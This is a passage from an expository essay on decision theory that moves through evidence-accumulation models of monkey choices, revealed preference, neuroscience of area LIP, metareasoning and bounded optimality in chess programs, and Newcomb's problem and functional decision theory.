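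An expected-utility description of the task is much shorter. The options are to look left or right, the states are leftward and rightward motion, and a correct answer is worth one drink. If the monkey thinks rightward motion has probability q, looking right has an expected utility of q and looking left 1 − q, so it should choose the more likely direction. The description also covers unequal rewards. If correctly looking right earns two drinks and correctly looking left still earns one, the monkey should look right whenever q is above one third.

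The tally also determines the probability used in the table. If both directions were equally likely at the start and each glimpse is correct with probability 0.6, a tally of +3 means odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, in favour of "right", which is a probability of 0.77. But the table applies only once the monkey has stopped watching, and it doesn't determine when to stop.

A defender of the interaction view can add time to the model, so that the options at each moment are to look left, look right or keep watching, and the threshold is part of the policy. Suppose the next trial starts one second after each answer. In the simplified model, a threshold of 3 then yields about 0.55 drinks per second and a threshold of 6 only 0.41. If the gap is ten seconds, the higher threshold is better, yielding 0.082 drinks per second compared with 0.074. The statisticians Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved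 in 1948 that, for choosing between two simple hypotheses, a rule of this kind needs the fewest observations on average for its level of accuracy. So one can arrive at accumulation to a threshold by asking what a good policy would be, without examining the brain.

Roitman and Shadlen's monkeys didn't quite follow the incentives, though. The experimenters withheld the drink until at least 0.8 seconds after the dots appeared for one monkey, and 1.2 seconds for the other, so answering earlier gained them nothing. Yet when the motion was strong, they answered after about 0.42 seconds. A threshold model easily explains this, because the tally had already reached the threshold. The expected-utility model can explain it too if watching dots is unpleasant, but the main evidence that it is unpleasant would be the same response times the model is supposed to explain.

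Response times can be observed from outside the agent, so they are a problem for theories that predict only which option someone picks. They are less of a problem for the interaction view, because the timing of an answer can count as part of the output.

### The case for ignoring the process

Economists have often been content to predict only which option people choose. Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of this in his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. An expert billiard player makes shots as if he had worked out the paths of the balls with complicated formulas. He hasn't, but someone who assumes that he has will predict his shots well. Friedman concluded that we should judge a theory by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. He had already used the billiard player in a 1948 paper with Savage, whose decision table also leaves out how people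 choose.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to do without utility and start from choices. *Preferences* (Guala) summarises Samuelson's basic restriction: someone who selects one batch of goods over another does not at the same time select the second over the first. This became the theory of revealed preference. *Choice and Process* (Benhabib and Bisin, 2008) explains its modern form, in which a theory of choice is a complete list of what a person would pick from every possible set of options. A few axioms summarise the list. One of them, consistency, requires that someone who picks coffee from a menu of coffee, tea and juice still picks coffee when the juice has run out. People who satisfy the axioms choose as if they were maximising some function, but the function adds no information to the list.

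Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defend this approach against economists who want to use brain scans and psychology. They argue, in a passage quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion (2015), that a new theory inspired by such evidence adds to economics only if it predicts new behaviour, which economists can test by looking at choices. On this view, psychology may suggest a theory, but economists can confirm it only by observing choices.

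The strictest form of revealed preference equates a preference with a pattern of choice, which is hard to maintain when people are uncertain. In Guala's example, Tony and Vincent have different preferences but both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but believes it is closed. Similarly, a monkey may look left because it saw leftward motion or because it has learned that the left target gives more reward. We can infer its preferences from its choices if we know its beliefs, or its beliefs if we know its preferences, but we can't infer both from a single choice.

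Gul and Pesendorfer's dilemma doesn't depend on that strict form, and it is harder to answer. The simplified dots model suggests a reply. A viewer with a threshold of 3 and glimpses that are right 60% of the time takes about eight glimpses to answer and is correct 77% of the time. A viewer who answers after a single glimpse is equally accurate if that glimpse is right 77% of the time. If both raise their thresholds by 1 to be more careful, the first viewer improves to 84% and the second to 92%. Someone who had recorded only their choices could not have predicted this difference, but someone who had also timed them could have. Gul and Pesendorfer could still insist on checking the prediction against choices, which seems reasonable, but making the prediction required information about the process.

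Benhabib and Bisin generalise the point. Suppose that prices and income affect a shopper's excitement with strength γ, and excitement affects what the shopper buys with strength α. Purchases alone reveal only the product, αγ. Measuring excitement, perhaps through heart rate, gives a separate estimate of γ and so a better prediction of purchases. Benhabib and Bisin agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists shouldn't reject a theory of choice merely because nobody can find a maximising process in the brain. They also admitted in 2008 that they struggled to name a model of the decision process that had greatly improved anyone's understanding of choice.

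### Watching people choose between gambles

Two theories can also predict the same choice but disagree about the steps that lead to it. Suppose gamble A pays 40 or 20 and gamble B pays 45 or 5, with both prizes equally likely in each gamble. Someone who weights each prize by its probability values A at 30 and B at 25, and chooses A. In 2006, the psychologists Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed a different procedure, the priority heuristic. Someone using it first compares the smaller prizes and, if they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, chooses the gamble whose smaller prize is higher. Here the difference is 15 and the threshold is 4.5, so this person also chooses A, but without weighting any prize by its probability.

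Eric Johnson, Michael Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Martijn Willemsen tested the steps in a 2008 paper, *Process Models Deserve Process Data*. They hid the prizes and probabilities behind boxes on a computer screen, so participants had to move the mouse to a box to see its contents. Someone who uses the heuristic should mostly move between the two gambles to compare like with like, while someone who weights prizes by probabilities should move between each prize and its own probability. Participants made many more moves between prizes and their probabilities than the heuristic implies.

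This is evidence against the heuristic as a description of how people choose, even for pairs of gambles where it correctly predicts what they choose. It is weaker evidence for expected utility, because people can look at a prize and then at its probability without multiplying them.

### Real beliefs without brain scans

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Biologists study fossils as evidence about extinct animals. Economists may likewise have only choices as evidence and still be studying preferences and beliefs. The kind of evidence a science uses also changes as its instruments improve, so Dietrich and List see no reason for economics to restrict itself to choices for ever.

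Their positive argument has three premises. First, the best theories of economic choice include preferences and beliefs. Second, a science normally accepts that the things its best theories refer to exist, as physicists do with electrons, unless there is independent reason to doubt the theories. Third, economics is a normal science. They conclude that economists should provisionally treat preferences and beliefs as real states of people's minds.

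The difference matters in practice. Dietrich and List use an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a dinner guest chooses a medium apple over a large one and a small one. When the large apple is gone, the guest takes the small one. These choices violate consistency, but they make sense if the guest is being polite and never takes the largest apple on offer. The guest could also be seeking approval or following some other rule that leads to the same choices. Asking the guest would help decide between these explanations, and the right one might predict what the guest does at the next party.

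Guala thinks Dietrich and List win this argument too easily. They count a state as a preference if it motivates action in the right way, and by that standard economists have been talking about mental states all along. But the economists who wanted more psychology were asking their colleagues to study how people form preferences, which is asking for much more. Guala proposes that a preference is a disposition to choose, given certain beliefs, and that very different mechanisms can produce it. A committee, for example, can have a preference, and human psychology alone won't explain how it got one.

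Both positions are compatible with the interaction view, even though a decision table leaves out how the monkey came to its belief about the dots. In *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology* (1991), the philosopher Philip Pettit pointed out another omission. People usually deliberate about the properties of their options, such as whether a restaurant is cheap or close to home, and want an option because of them. Decision theory starts from how much people want each outcome, so it leaves much of this reasoning to ordinary psychology. The drift-diffusion model doesn't describe that reasoning either, because a monkey watching dots already knows that it wants the drink.

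Whether the gap matters again depends on what we use decision theory for. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that we should treat beliefs and utilities as psychologically real when we use the theory to describe people, but that we need the behaviourist reading when we use it to say how they ought to choose.

Dietrich and List also decline to go further and explain behaviour by the brain instead of the mind. They imagine explaining why a cat comes into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food. We could try to trace the signals from the cat's nose through its neurons to its legs, or we could suppose that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen. The second explanation is simpler and easier to adapt. If the cat smells food in the living room instead, we can predict at once that it will go there, whereas we would have to rebuild the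 neural explanation from the start. The brain is not always the best level at which to explain what the cat does, even if every fact about the cat's mind depends on facts about its brain.

### Where in the brain is the tally?

Neuroscientists have nevertheless found activity in the brain that looks much like the tally. Roitman and Shadlen recorded 54 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, or LIP, a part of the parietal cortex that is active when monkeys plan eye movements. While a monkey watched the dots, these neurons gradually fired faster if it was going to choose the target they responded to, and their firing rate rose more steeply when the motion was stronger. On single trials, however, their activity was only weakly related to response time.

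If LIP computes the decision, silencing it should impair the decision. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, tested this in two monkeys by comparing LIP with the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to visual motion. They first measured how well each neuron's firing predicted the monkey's choice when the stimulus stayed the same, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. LIP neurons averaged 0.70 and MT neurons only 0.54. They then injected a drug that temporarily silences neurons. In six sessions with MT silenced, the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion fell by 68.5%. In 21 sessions with LIP silenced, it fell by 3.7%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change.

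The drug had clearly reached LIP, because in another task, where the monkeys were free to look at either of two targets, they chose the one on the affected side about 9% less often. So the area whose activity best predicted the judgement did not seem to be necessary for making it. But the experiment couldn't show whether silencing LIP would slow the monkeys' decisions, because they had to watch the motion for a fixed time before answering.

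Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, suspected that the rest of the brain had made up for the loss. They silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue in four monkeys and tracked the effect from trial to trial. At first the monkeys were biased against the target on the affected side. In sessions with a clear effect, they initially chose correctly only about 60% of the time when that target was correct, compared with 80–100% for the other one. The bias had almost disappeared after 500 trials, although the neurons were still silent. In three of the monkeys, it was also weaker in later sessions.

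Katz and colleagues had looked for signs of compensation and found none, so the two experiments' results don't fully agree. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that the earlier study silenced too few of the relevant neurons, and that its conspicuous moving patterns gave the monkeys less reason to accumulate evidence. In *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006) shifted monkeys' choices by stimulating LIP neurons electrically, which also suggests that LIP has some causal role. Katz and colleagues reply that the current can also activate connected areas.

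The threshold may be outside LIP. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that when researchers silenced the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that helps control eye movements, activity in LIP built up more gradually and reached a higher level before the monkey answered (26.4 compared with 20.6). This suggests that LIP carries something like the tally, and that a region downstream detects when the tally is high enough.

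A more recent experiment, reported in *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, separated when a decision ends from what is decided. Monkeys first looked at a neutral target to show that they had seen enough, which made the dots disappear, and then reported the direction with a second eye movement. The researchers recorded 3,566 LIP neurons and found separate but coordinated signals for when to decide and what to decide. The ordinary decision table covers only what to decide.

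The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscientists, recorded from much more of the brain. Its map, published in 2025, covers 621,733 neurons in 279 brain areas, recorded from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. The mice turned a small wheel to move a striped patch to the centre of a screen. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere. But the LIP experiments show that an area can carry information about a choice without the choice depending on it, so the map can't be used to identify which of these areas the choice depends on.

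These findings give Dietrich and List some support. If other tissue can take over within a few hundred trials, a theory that identifies the choice with activity in one area will soon be wrong about the same monkey doing the same task. A description in terms of a tally and a threshold may still be right. It describes a process without mentioning neurons, so rejecting the reduction to brain areas is no reason to adopt the interaction view.

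### Deciding while moving

In both the decision table and the simplest drift-diffusion model, an agent first decides and then acts. The neuroscientist Paul Cisek has argued that brains usually do both at once. In an experiment he published with John Kalaska in 2005, monkeys saw two possible targets for a reach before a cue showed which was correct. Recordings showed that neurons for both reaches were active together until the cue appeared. Cisek's affordance competition hypothesis is that the brain prepares several actions in parallel and that choosing is the competition between them, which new sensory information can influence at any time.

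People change their minds mid-movement even in the dots task. In a 2009 experiment by Arbora Resulaj and colleagues, participants answered by moving a handle to one of two targets, and the dots vanished as soon as the hand started to move. On some trials the hand headed towards one target and then turned to the other. These changes corrected errors more often than they introduced them, apparently because the brain was still processing what the participant had seen just before moving.

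Nathan Lepora and Giovanni Pezzulo took this further in *Embodied Choice* (2015), which compares three computer models of a perceptual choice. In the first, the agent decides and then moves. In the second, it starts moving while it is still deciding, but the movement doesn't affect the decision. In the third, the movement feeds back into the decision. As the hand approaches one target, the other becomes harder to reach, so the agent becomes more committed to the target it first preferred. The third model combined speed and accuracy better than the others and better accounted for the paths that people's hands take.

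Burr also sees decisions as embodied in this way. If that is right, the position of the hand not only reflects the decision but also helps determine its outcome. This looks like a third view, in which the decision process runs through the arm and the world as well as the agent.

However, the evidence doesn't require a new kind of model. We can keep the boundary between agent and environment at the muscles, following Sutton and Barto's rule, and divide the reach into steps of a few milliseconds. The position and speed of the hand then belong to the environment, and at each step the agent responds to them with another small push. The difficulty of turning back is also part of the environment. A policy that specifies the next push for every history of hand positions and glimpses of the dots would predict the same swerves as Lepora and Pezzulo's third model.

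This description has no single moment of choice. No one push is the decision to go right, and a swerve is just a later push in another direction. That may not matter to someone who wants to predict the reach, but anyone who wants to know when the person decided will have to look at the whole movement, including the part that happens outside the agent.

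## A chess program deciding how long to think

A chess player can see the whole position from the start, whereas someone judging moving dots has to wait for evidence to arrive. The rules of chess determine what every move can lead to, but working out which move is best can take far longer than the game allows. Tournament players have limited time on a clock and lose if it runs out, so a minute spent on one move leaves a minute less for the others.

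Expected utility can rank the moves once each has a number, such as the chance of winning after playing it, but it doesn't account for the time spent finding those numbers. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian describe a chess program that always finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They call such a program calculatively rational because it eventually returns what would have been the best choice when it started thinking, but in a tournament it would run out of time first.

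In *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991), the economist Lipman quotes Savage's 1967 discussion of a bet on a remote digit of π, which might cost more to compute than the prize is worth. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good called the standard that allows for this cost "type II rationality", which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs" (quoted by Russell and Subramanian). Ordinary, or type I, rationality ignores those costs.

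### What a search is worth

To apply Good's standard, a program can treat thinking as a choice. In *Selecting Computations*, Tolpin and Shimony (2012) distinguish the object-level problem of which action to take from the metalevel problem of which computations to do before acting. They credit Matheson with noticing in 1968 that decision theory also applies to the metalevel problem, an idea he took from Howard's work on the value of information.

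Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, applied this to games by giving each step of a search a utility of its own. Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, set out the theory that Russell and Wefald developed from it. The net value of a computation S is

V(S) = Δ(S) − TC(|S|).

Here Δ(S) is the benefit of computation S, meaning how much better the move chosen after S is than the move the program would play now. The length of the computation is |S|, and TC is the cost of that much time. The benefit is uncertain in advance, so the program uses its expected value. The program keeps running the computation with the highest expected net value until no computation has an expected net value above zero, and then plays the move that looks best.

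Suppose a program estimates its chance of winning as 0.60 with move A and 0.55 with move B. A deeper search of B would show it to be worth 0.75 with probability 0.3, and about 0.46 otherwise. If the search finds 0.75, the program will play B, and if not, it will play A. The expected value of the move it plays is therefore

0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.645.

Playing A immediately is worth 0.60, so the search is worthwhile only if the time it takes reduces the program's winning chances by less than 0.045. If each second on the clock reduces them by 0.002, a ten-second search reduces them by 0.02 and is worth running, but a thirty-second search reduces them by 0.06 and is not.

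All of this benefit comes from the chance that the program will change its move. If the search could only show B to be worth 0.59 or 0.51, it would have no value, because the program would play A in both cases.

However, a program that values one search at a time can stop searching too soon. Suppose a first search of B is equally likely to return 0.59 or 0.51, and that after 0.59, a second search is equally likely to show that B is worth 0.79 or 0.39. A program that values the first search as if it were the last gives it no value and plays A. If the program instead searched B, and searched again after a result of 0.59, the expected value of its move would be 0.6475, minus the value of the time used.

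Russell and Wefald treated each step as the last, while showing that this assumption doesn't hold in general. It still worked well in practice. Their program for the board game Othello clearly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions the same way, while examining far fewer positions.

### Thinking on the environment's side

The chess example fits the same kind of table as the can-collecting robot. The state is the program's two estimates instead of the battery's charge, and c is the penalty for searching.

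| Estimates now | Action | Estimates next | Probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.60, B 0.55 | play A | – | 1 | 0.60 |
| A 0.60, B 0.55 | play B | – | 1 | 0.55 |
| A 0.60, B 0.55 | search B | A 0.60, B 0.75 | 0.3 | −c |
| A 0.60, B 0.55 | search B | A 0.60, B 0.46 | 0.7 | −c |
| A 0.60, B 0.75 | play B | – | 1 | 0.75 |
| A 0.60, B 0.46 | play A | – | 1 | 0.60 |

The search is one of the purely mental actions that Sutton and Barto allow for. The estimates belong to the environment under their rule of absolute control, because the agent can order a search of B but can't choose what the search will find. The agent is then only the part of the program that decides whether to search or play, and it acts on the search, which most people would call the thinking.

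In a footnote, Schut and Wooldridge object that decision theory treats the decision process as an interaction between an agent and its environment, which they find unintuitive because it puts the process outside the agent. This placement seems less odd if we compare the search to doing a long sum on paper. A person decides whether to start the sum and when to give up, but has to finish it to learn the answer.

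A table that includes the search, unlike a table of moves alone, also explains why a good player may play A immediately in a five-minute game but look into B in a five-hour one. The position and the first impressions are the same in both games, and only c differs.

### Deciding how to decide

The program also needed time to work out that the search was worth 0.045. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, point out that an agent has to divide its resources between reasoning about its reasoning and solving the problem. But finding the best division takes time too, and so does deciding how long to spend finding it. According to Russell and Subramanian, the metalevel problem is often harder than the original one. A chess position may offer thirty moves, but there are vastly more orders in which a program could search the positions that follow from them.

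In everyday life, people stop deciding how to decide at some point. The philosopher Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, sees the problem as explaining what makes it rational to stop. Mongin, in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, discusses the regress as one of three possible reasons to doubt that optimising is always rational.

Lipman replies by assigning the regress to the modeler rather than the decision-maker. In his example, someone can take either $100 or a sum that is $200 if a given 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. They can see the number but can't tell whether it is prime, so both answers seem possible even though logic rules one out. In Lipman's model, thinking consists of eliminating such logically impossible states.

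The modeller starts with the set of available actions, here the two payments. The person is unsure what the payments are worth, so the modeller adds the ways of finding out, such as using a calculator, to the set. The person may also be unsure whether the calculator can handle the number, so the modeller adds the ways of settling that question too. Lipman asks whether this process ever reaches a set that includes every way the person has of reducing their uncertainty about the options in it.

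The finite levels are generally not enough, because a plan that investigates one question from the first level, then one from the second, and so on without end does not belong to any of them. Lipman combines all the finite levels into one set, adds the ways of thinking about that set, and continues from there. He proves that this process eventually reaches a set that stops growing, as long as there is some limit, possibly infinite, on how much a single computation can reveal. The person then picks the option in that set that seems best, which may be to take the $100 or to start calculating.

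The proof answers Savage's worry about paradox by showing that someone can think imperfectly and still choose what seems to them the best way of thinking. It is much less useful to a chess program, because it doesn't show how to construct the final set and it takes the person's first impression of every option as given.

Lipman also assumes that picking the best-looking option takes no further effort. He asks why anyone would choose something other than what they think best. That is a fair point about motives, but people can also overlook an option, as in one of Lipman's own examples. Someone with 45,000 options will probably notice that one is always better than another if the two are listed next to each other, but not if the better one is in the 20,000th row. Lipman could say that the person has a poor first impression of that row, but then first impressions replace an account of how the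 person searches the list.

### Choosing a program instead of a move

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by changing what is to be optimised. Instead of the best move, or the best series of computations for finding it, they look for the best program for a given machine. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the machine can run would do better on average:

l* = the program l in L(M) with the highest V(l, M, E).

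Here M is the machine, L(M) is the set of programs it can run, E is the range of environments it may face, and V is the average utility of the outcome when the program runs in those environments. Every step takes real time, including the steps spent deciding what to compute, so V doesn't need a separate penalty for thinking. A chess program that spends too long deciding how to think will lose more games.

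There is always a best program, because the machine's finite memory can hold only a finite number of different programs. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold two to the power of about 67 million. At least one of them must have an expected score under tournament conditions that no other beats.

They can calculate the best program in much simpler cases, such as a mail-sorting machine that must read the address on each letter before the next letter arrives. In one numerical example, there are three procedures to choose from:

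| Procedure | Running time | Value of its answer |
|---|---|---|
| quick | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. The slow procedure finishes in time with probability 0.3, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The medium one scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running the quick procedure and then the medium one also scores 0.25, and no combination does better. On a machine twice as fast, the slow procedure would score 0.455 and the medium one 0.375. The best program therefore depends on the machine's speed, which an ordinary decision table leaves out.

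### Who chooses the program?

The program's designers choose it. Russell and Subramanian write that "it is over programs that designers have control", and they place the utility function outside both the agent and its environment, as a definition of the designer's problem. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, similarly calls the best program for a finite machine the one "that we should aim for", where "we" means the people who build it.

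The designer is then a second agent, whose environment contains the machine, the program and its opponents. The designer also takes time to think, which the formula doesn't count. The number of programs that fit into 8 megabytes has about 20 million digits, so no designer could compare them all.

Russell and Subramanian accept that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve when there are many programs to choose from. They therefore propose a weaker standard: a program is good enough if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well as any other program does on the original machine. One program that meets this standard runs a procedure suited to a one-second deadline, then one suited to two seconds, then four, then eight, and so on. In the example with three procedures, this program needs a machine no more than four times as fast to do at least as well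 as the best program does on the original machine.

The designer's one advantage over the program is being able to think before the clock starts. A month spent on a good rule for when to stop searching adds very little time per move if the program goes on to play a million games. The regress remains, but the part left unaccounted for now has less effect on each choice. Choosing a whole program also has advantages when others can predict what an agent will do, as in Newcomb's problem, but those have nothing to do with saving time.

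### Do people plan like this?

Evolution and experience may have given people good habits of thinking, even though no designer chose those habits. In 2022 a group of psychologists published four experiments that tested this by having participants plan with mouse clicks. In the first, participants moved a cartoon spider through a web. Each of 16 places on the web was worth −10, −5, 5 or 10 points, with equal probability, and participants had to choose three moves that would earn as many points as possible. The points were hidden until a participant clicked on a place, and every click meant a three-second wait. Participants could stop clicking and move the spider whenever they liked.

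The psychologists modelled planning as a Markov decision process, much like the chess table. The state was what a participant had uncovered so far, and the actions were to uncover another place or stop. Uncovering a place had a fixed cost, and stopping earned the expected points from the best route found. The psychologists then worked out the best policy and compared people with it.

The first experiment's analysis covered 95 people, who each played 25 rounds. On average they earned 4.94 points more per round than random clicking would have, and 0.92 fewer than the best possible for their number of clicks. They used 81.5% of their clicks to explore a route that looked best so far, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. But this didn't show that they weighed costs against benefits, because a simple habit of exploring the most promising route did nearly as well. The optimal model best predicted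 the clicks of 45 participants, and versions of the simple habit best predicted those of 41.

The next two experiments changed where the large gains and losses could be, so that different habits worked best. In the second, the psychologists divided 298 participants between three versions of the web. Those with the large amounts at the start of each route tended to compare the starts of several routes, while those with them at the end tended to follow one route all the way. In the third, the psychologists divided 291 people similarly but let them click anywhere, and those with the largest amounts at the far end usually looked there first. No single habit explains all these results. Over the four experiments, the optimal model predicted people's clicks better than flexible combinations of simple rules in seven of eight environments.

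People were still biased towards planning forwards. When large amounts could be anywhere and participants could click in any order, 92.4% of their clicks continued forwards from the start or from a place they had already uncovered, compared with 75.5% for the optimal model. Russell and Wefald's shortcut of valuing each step as if it were the last generally did badly at earning points and at predicting what people did. The experiments therefore don't show how people come so close to the best policy.

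Clicks are also only indirect evidence about thinking. A click reveals a number the participant had no other way of knowing, while a chess player who looks further ahead learns what follows from a position already in view. The web also displayed everything participants had uncovered, so they didn't have to remember it. The psychologists estimated how burdensome each person found a click from that person's clicks, which makes the number of clicks weak evidence for the model. The order of the clicks, and how it changed from one web to another, is stronger evidence.

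Bounded optimality is also hard to apply to people because it assumes a fixed machine. *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality* (2023) proposes that thinking can change some of the limits on thinking, which makes those limits part of what a person is optimising. A chess player who spends a winter memorising endgames will need less time to find the right move in spring, so choosing how to think includes choosing what some of those limits will be later.

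### What remains outside the table

The table for the chess program includes the search, the penalty for the time it takes and its effect on the move, but not the program's comparison of 0.645 − c with 0.60. We could add that comparison as another action, but then the program would need a further comparison to decide whether to make it. Russell and Wefald's method therefore moves the line between agent and environment inward but still leaves part of the decision process inside the agent. In practice this may be enough. If the comparison takes a thousandth of a second and the search takes ten seconds, ignoring the comparison does almost no harm.

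Bounded optimality accounts for all of the program's thinking, but it remains close to the interaction view. Russell and Subramanian are concerned first with what an agent does, "not necessarily what it thinks, or even whether it thinks at all". Two programs that make the same moves at the same times get the same score. The machine's speed and memory matter only because they limit what it can do and when. A defender of the interaction view can accept this, since the theory uses these facts about the agent's insides just as it uses facts about a robot's battery.

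Judging a single move is harder. Suppose B really is worth 0.75, but searching would have taken too long and the program plays A. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* uses the term "rational irrationality" for cases in which good deliberation seems to lead to an irrational act, and describes two common responses. One is to relax the standard for acts. The other is to judge an act by the deliberation that produced it, so that A was the rational move because it was rational to stop searching. The second response is consistent with Simon's view that we can't judge a choice from behaviour alone. Another program might play A after the same number of seconds because a fault made it skip B, and an observer who saw only the moves and the clock could not tell the two programs apart.

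## Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma: when the world contains a model of the decision process

An opponent who has studied a chess program may be able to predict its next move and prepare for it. The way the program decides then affects the game before the program moves. Decision theorists study this possibility through Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

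Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give a standard version of Newcomb's problem. A player faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor, who has been right 99% of the time in such cases, has already filled the boxes and left. She put the million in box B only if she expected the player to take only box B.

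| | The predictor expected one box | The predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### Two ways to fill in the probabilities

Evidential decision theory is the rule to choose the option that would be the best news to learn one had chosen. It weights each outcome by its probability given the act. Taking only box B is strong evidence that the predictor expected it, so the two options are worth

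one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

Evidential reasoning favours taking one box even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If she is right with probability a whatever the player does, the expected payoff is 1,000,000a for one box and 1,001,000 − 1,000,000a for both. The first is larger when a exceeds 0.5005.

An agent following causal decision theory chooses the option whose effects it expects to be best. Nothing the player does now can change what is in box B. If p is the player's probability that box B is full, taking only box B is worth $1,000,000p and taking both boxes is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

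The theories disagree even though the table meets the usual conditions. The predictor sometimes makes mistakes, so no state rules out an option, and the player can't affect the column. These conditions were enough for the theories to agree in the umbrella example because taking the umbrella neither caused rain nor was evidence of it. Taking only box B doesn't cause the column but is evidence about it, and each theory treats that evidence differently.

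### What the predictor responds to

In the reinforcement learning loop, an agent affects its environment only through its actions. Newcomb's predictor responds instead to a model of how the player decides. Suppose two players each take both boxes. One always meant to, while the other firmly intended to leave box A but grabbed it on an impulse nobody could have foreseen. The first will probably leave with $1,000 and the second with $1,001,000. Their actions are the same, but the predictor found different things when she studied how each of them decides.

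A defender of the interaction view can include the contents of box B in the state, just as the weather is part of the state in the umbrella problem. The act and the state then determine the outcome, but the table doesn't show how the state came about.

A problem called the smoking lesion suggests that this history may matter. In this imagined case, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of those who don't. Smoking is worth 1,000 and avoiding the cancer 1,000,000. Evidential reasoning recommends not smoking, for the same reason that it recommends taking one box. This looks like a mistake, because not smoking doesn't remove the lesion. Causal theorists conclude that taking only one box, which leaves $1,000 behind, is the same mistake.

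Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the two cases are alike, because the predictor reasons about the player's decision and the lesion does not. They argue that a causal decision theorist, if offered the chance before the prediction, would bind herself to take one box, since that would make the predictor more likely to put the million in. She would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, since that would do nothing for her health. So the cases differ even by causal standards, at least for someone who chooses before the prediction.

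### An exact copy in another room

The twin prisoner's dilemma replaces the predictor with a second agent. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. They know they reason the same way, and each cares only about her own money.

| | The twin cooperates | The twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | $1,000,000 each | agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
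| The agent defects | agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

The agent's own payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem. Under causal decision theory, she should defect, because defecting gets her $1,000 more whatever the twin does. The twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. Two evidential decision theorists would cooperate and get $1,000,000 each.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. He notes that a prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. One excellent way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of them in a replica of their situation and watch. The easiest replica to find is another person facing the same choice, such as a fellow prisoner, so the other prisoner's decision serves as the prediction. The replica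 can be imperfect, because the prediction's accuracy only has to exceed 50.05%. Lewis would defect even against a perfect twin. He also warns against dismissing Newcomb's problem as a fantasy, because prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

It isn't obvious whether the agent's boundary should include her exact copy. According to the blog post *Decisions are not about changing the world* (2018), only two worlds are possible here: both twins cooperate, or both defect. If so, two of the table's four cells are impossible. In the example of the driver's injured arm, an impossible cell was a sign that the boundary was in the wrong place. Moving the twin to the agent's side leaves a table with two rows and one column, in which cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000.

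The copy is also more reliable than many body parts, since a perfect copy matches the agent every time and the driver's arm did what the driver decided nine times out of ten. Leslie (1991) says that a person "quasi-causes" what an exact double does. In a universe whose two halves match, he can get a bird killed in the other half by throwing a stone at a bird in his own. Leslie accepts that this isn't real causation but thinks it is just as good for getting things done.

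A causal theorist can reply that the agent's decision doesn't cause the twin's, and that the same kind of decision just happens in both rooms. If someone seizes the agent's hand and makes it press the button for "defect", the twin's hand doesn't move. Sutton and Barto's rule of absolute control can't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what control is. Drawing the boundary around both twins also creates an agent with conflicting interests, since each twin would willingly take the other's million. The twins do share a way of deciding, which suggests drawing the boundary around that instead.

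### Choosing the output of a procedure

Functional decision theory is the rule to choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. It works in four steps:

1. Treat the agent's decision process as a mathematical function that takes beliefs and goals and returns an act.
2. Find everything in the world that depends on what this function returns. This includes the agent's own movements, a copy's movements and any accurate prediction of either.
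3. For each possible act, imagine that the function returns it. Change everything that depends on the function and keep the rest fixed.
4. Calculate the expected utility in each imagined case, and return the act with the highest.

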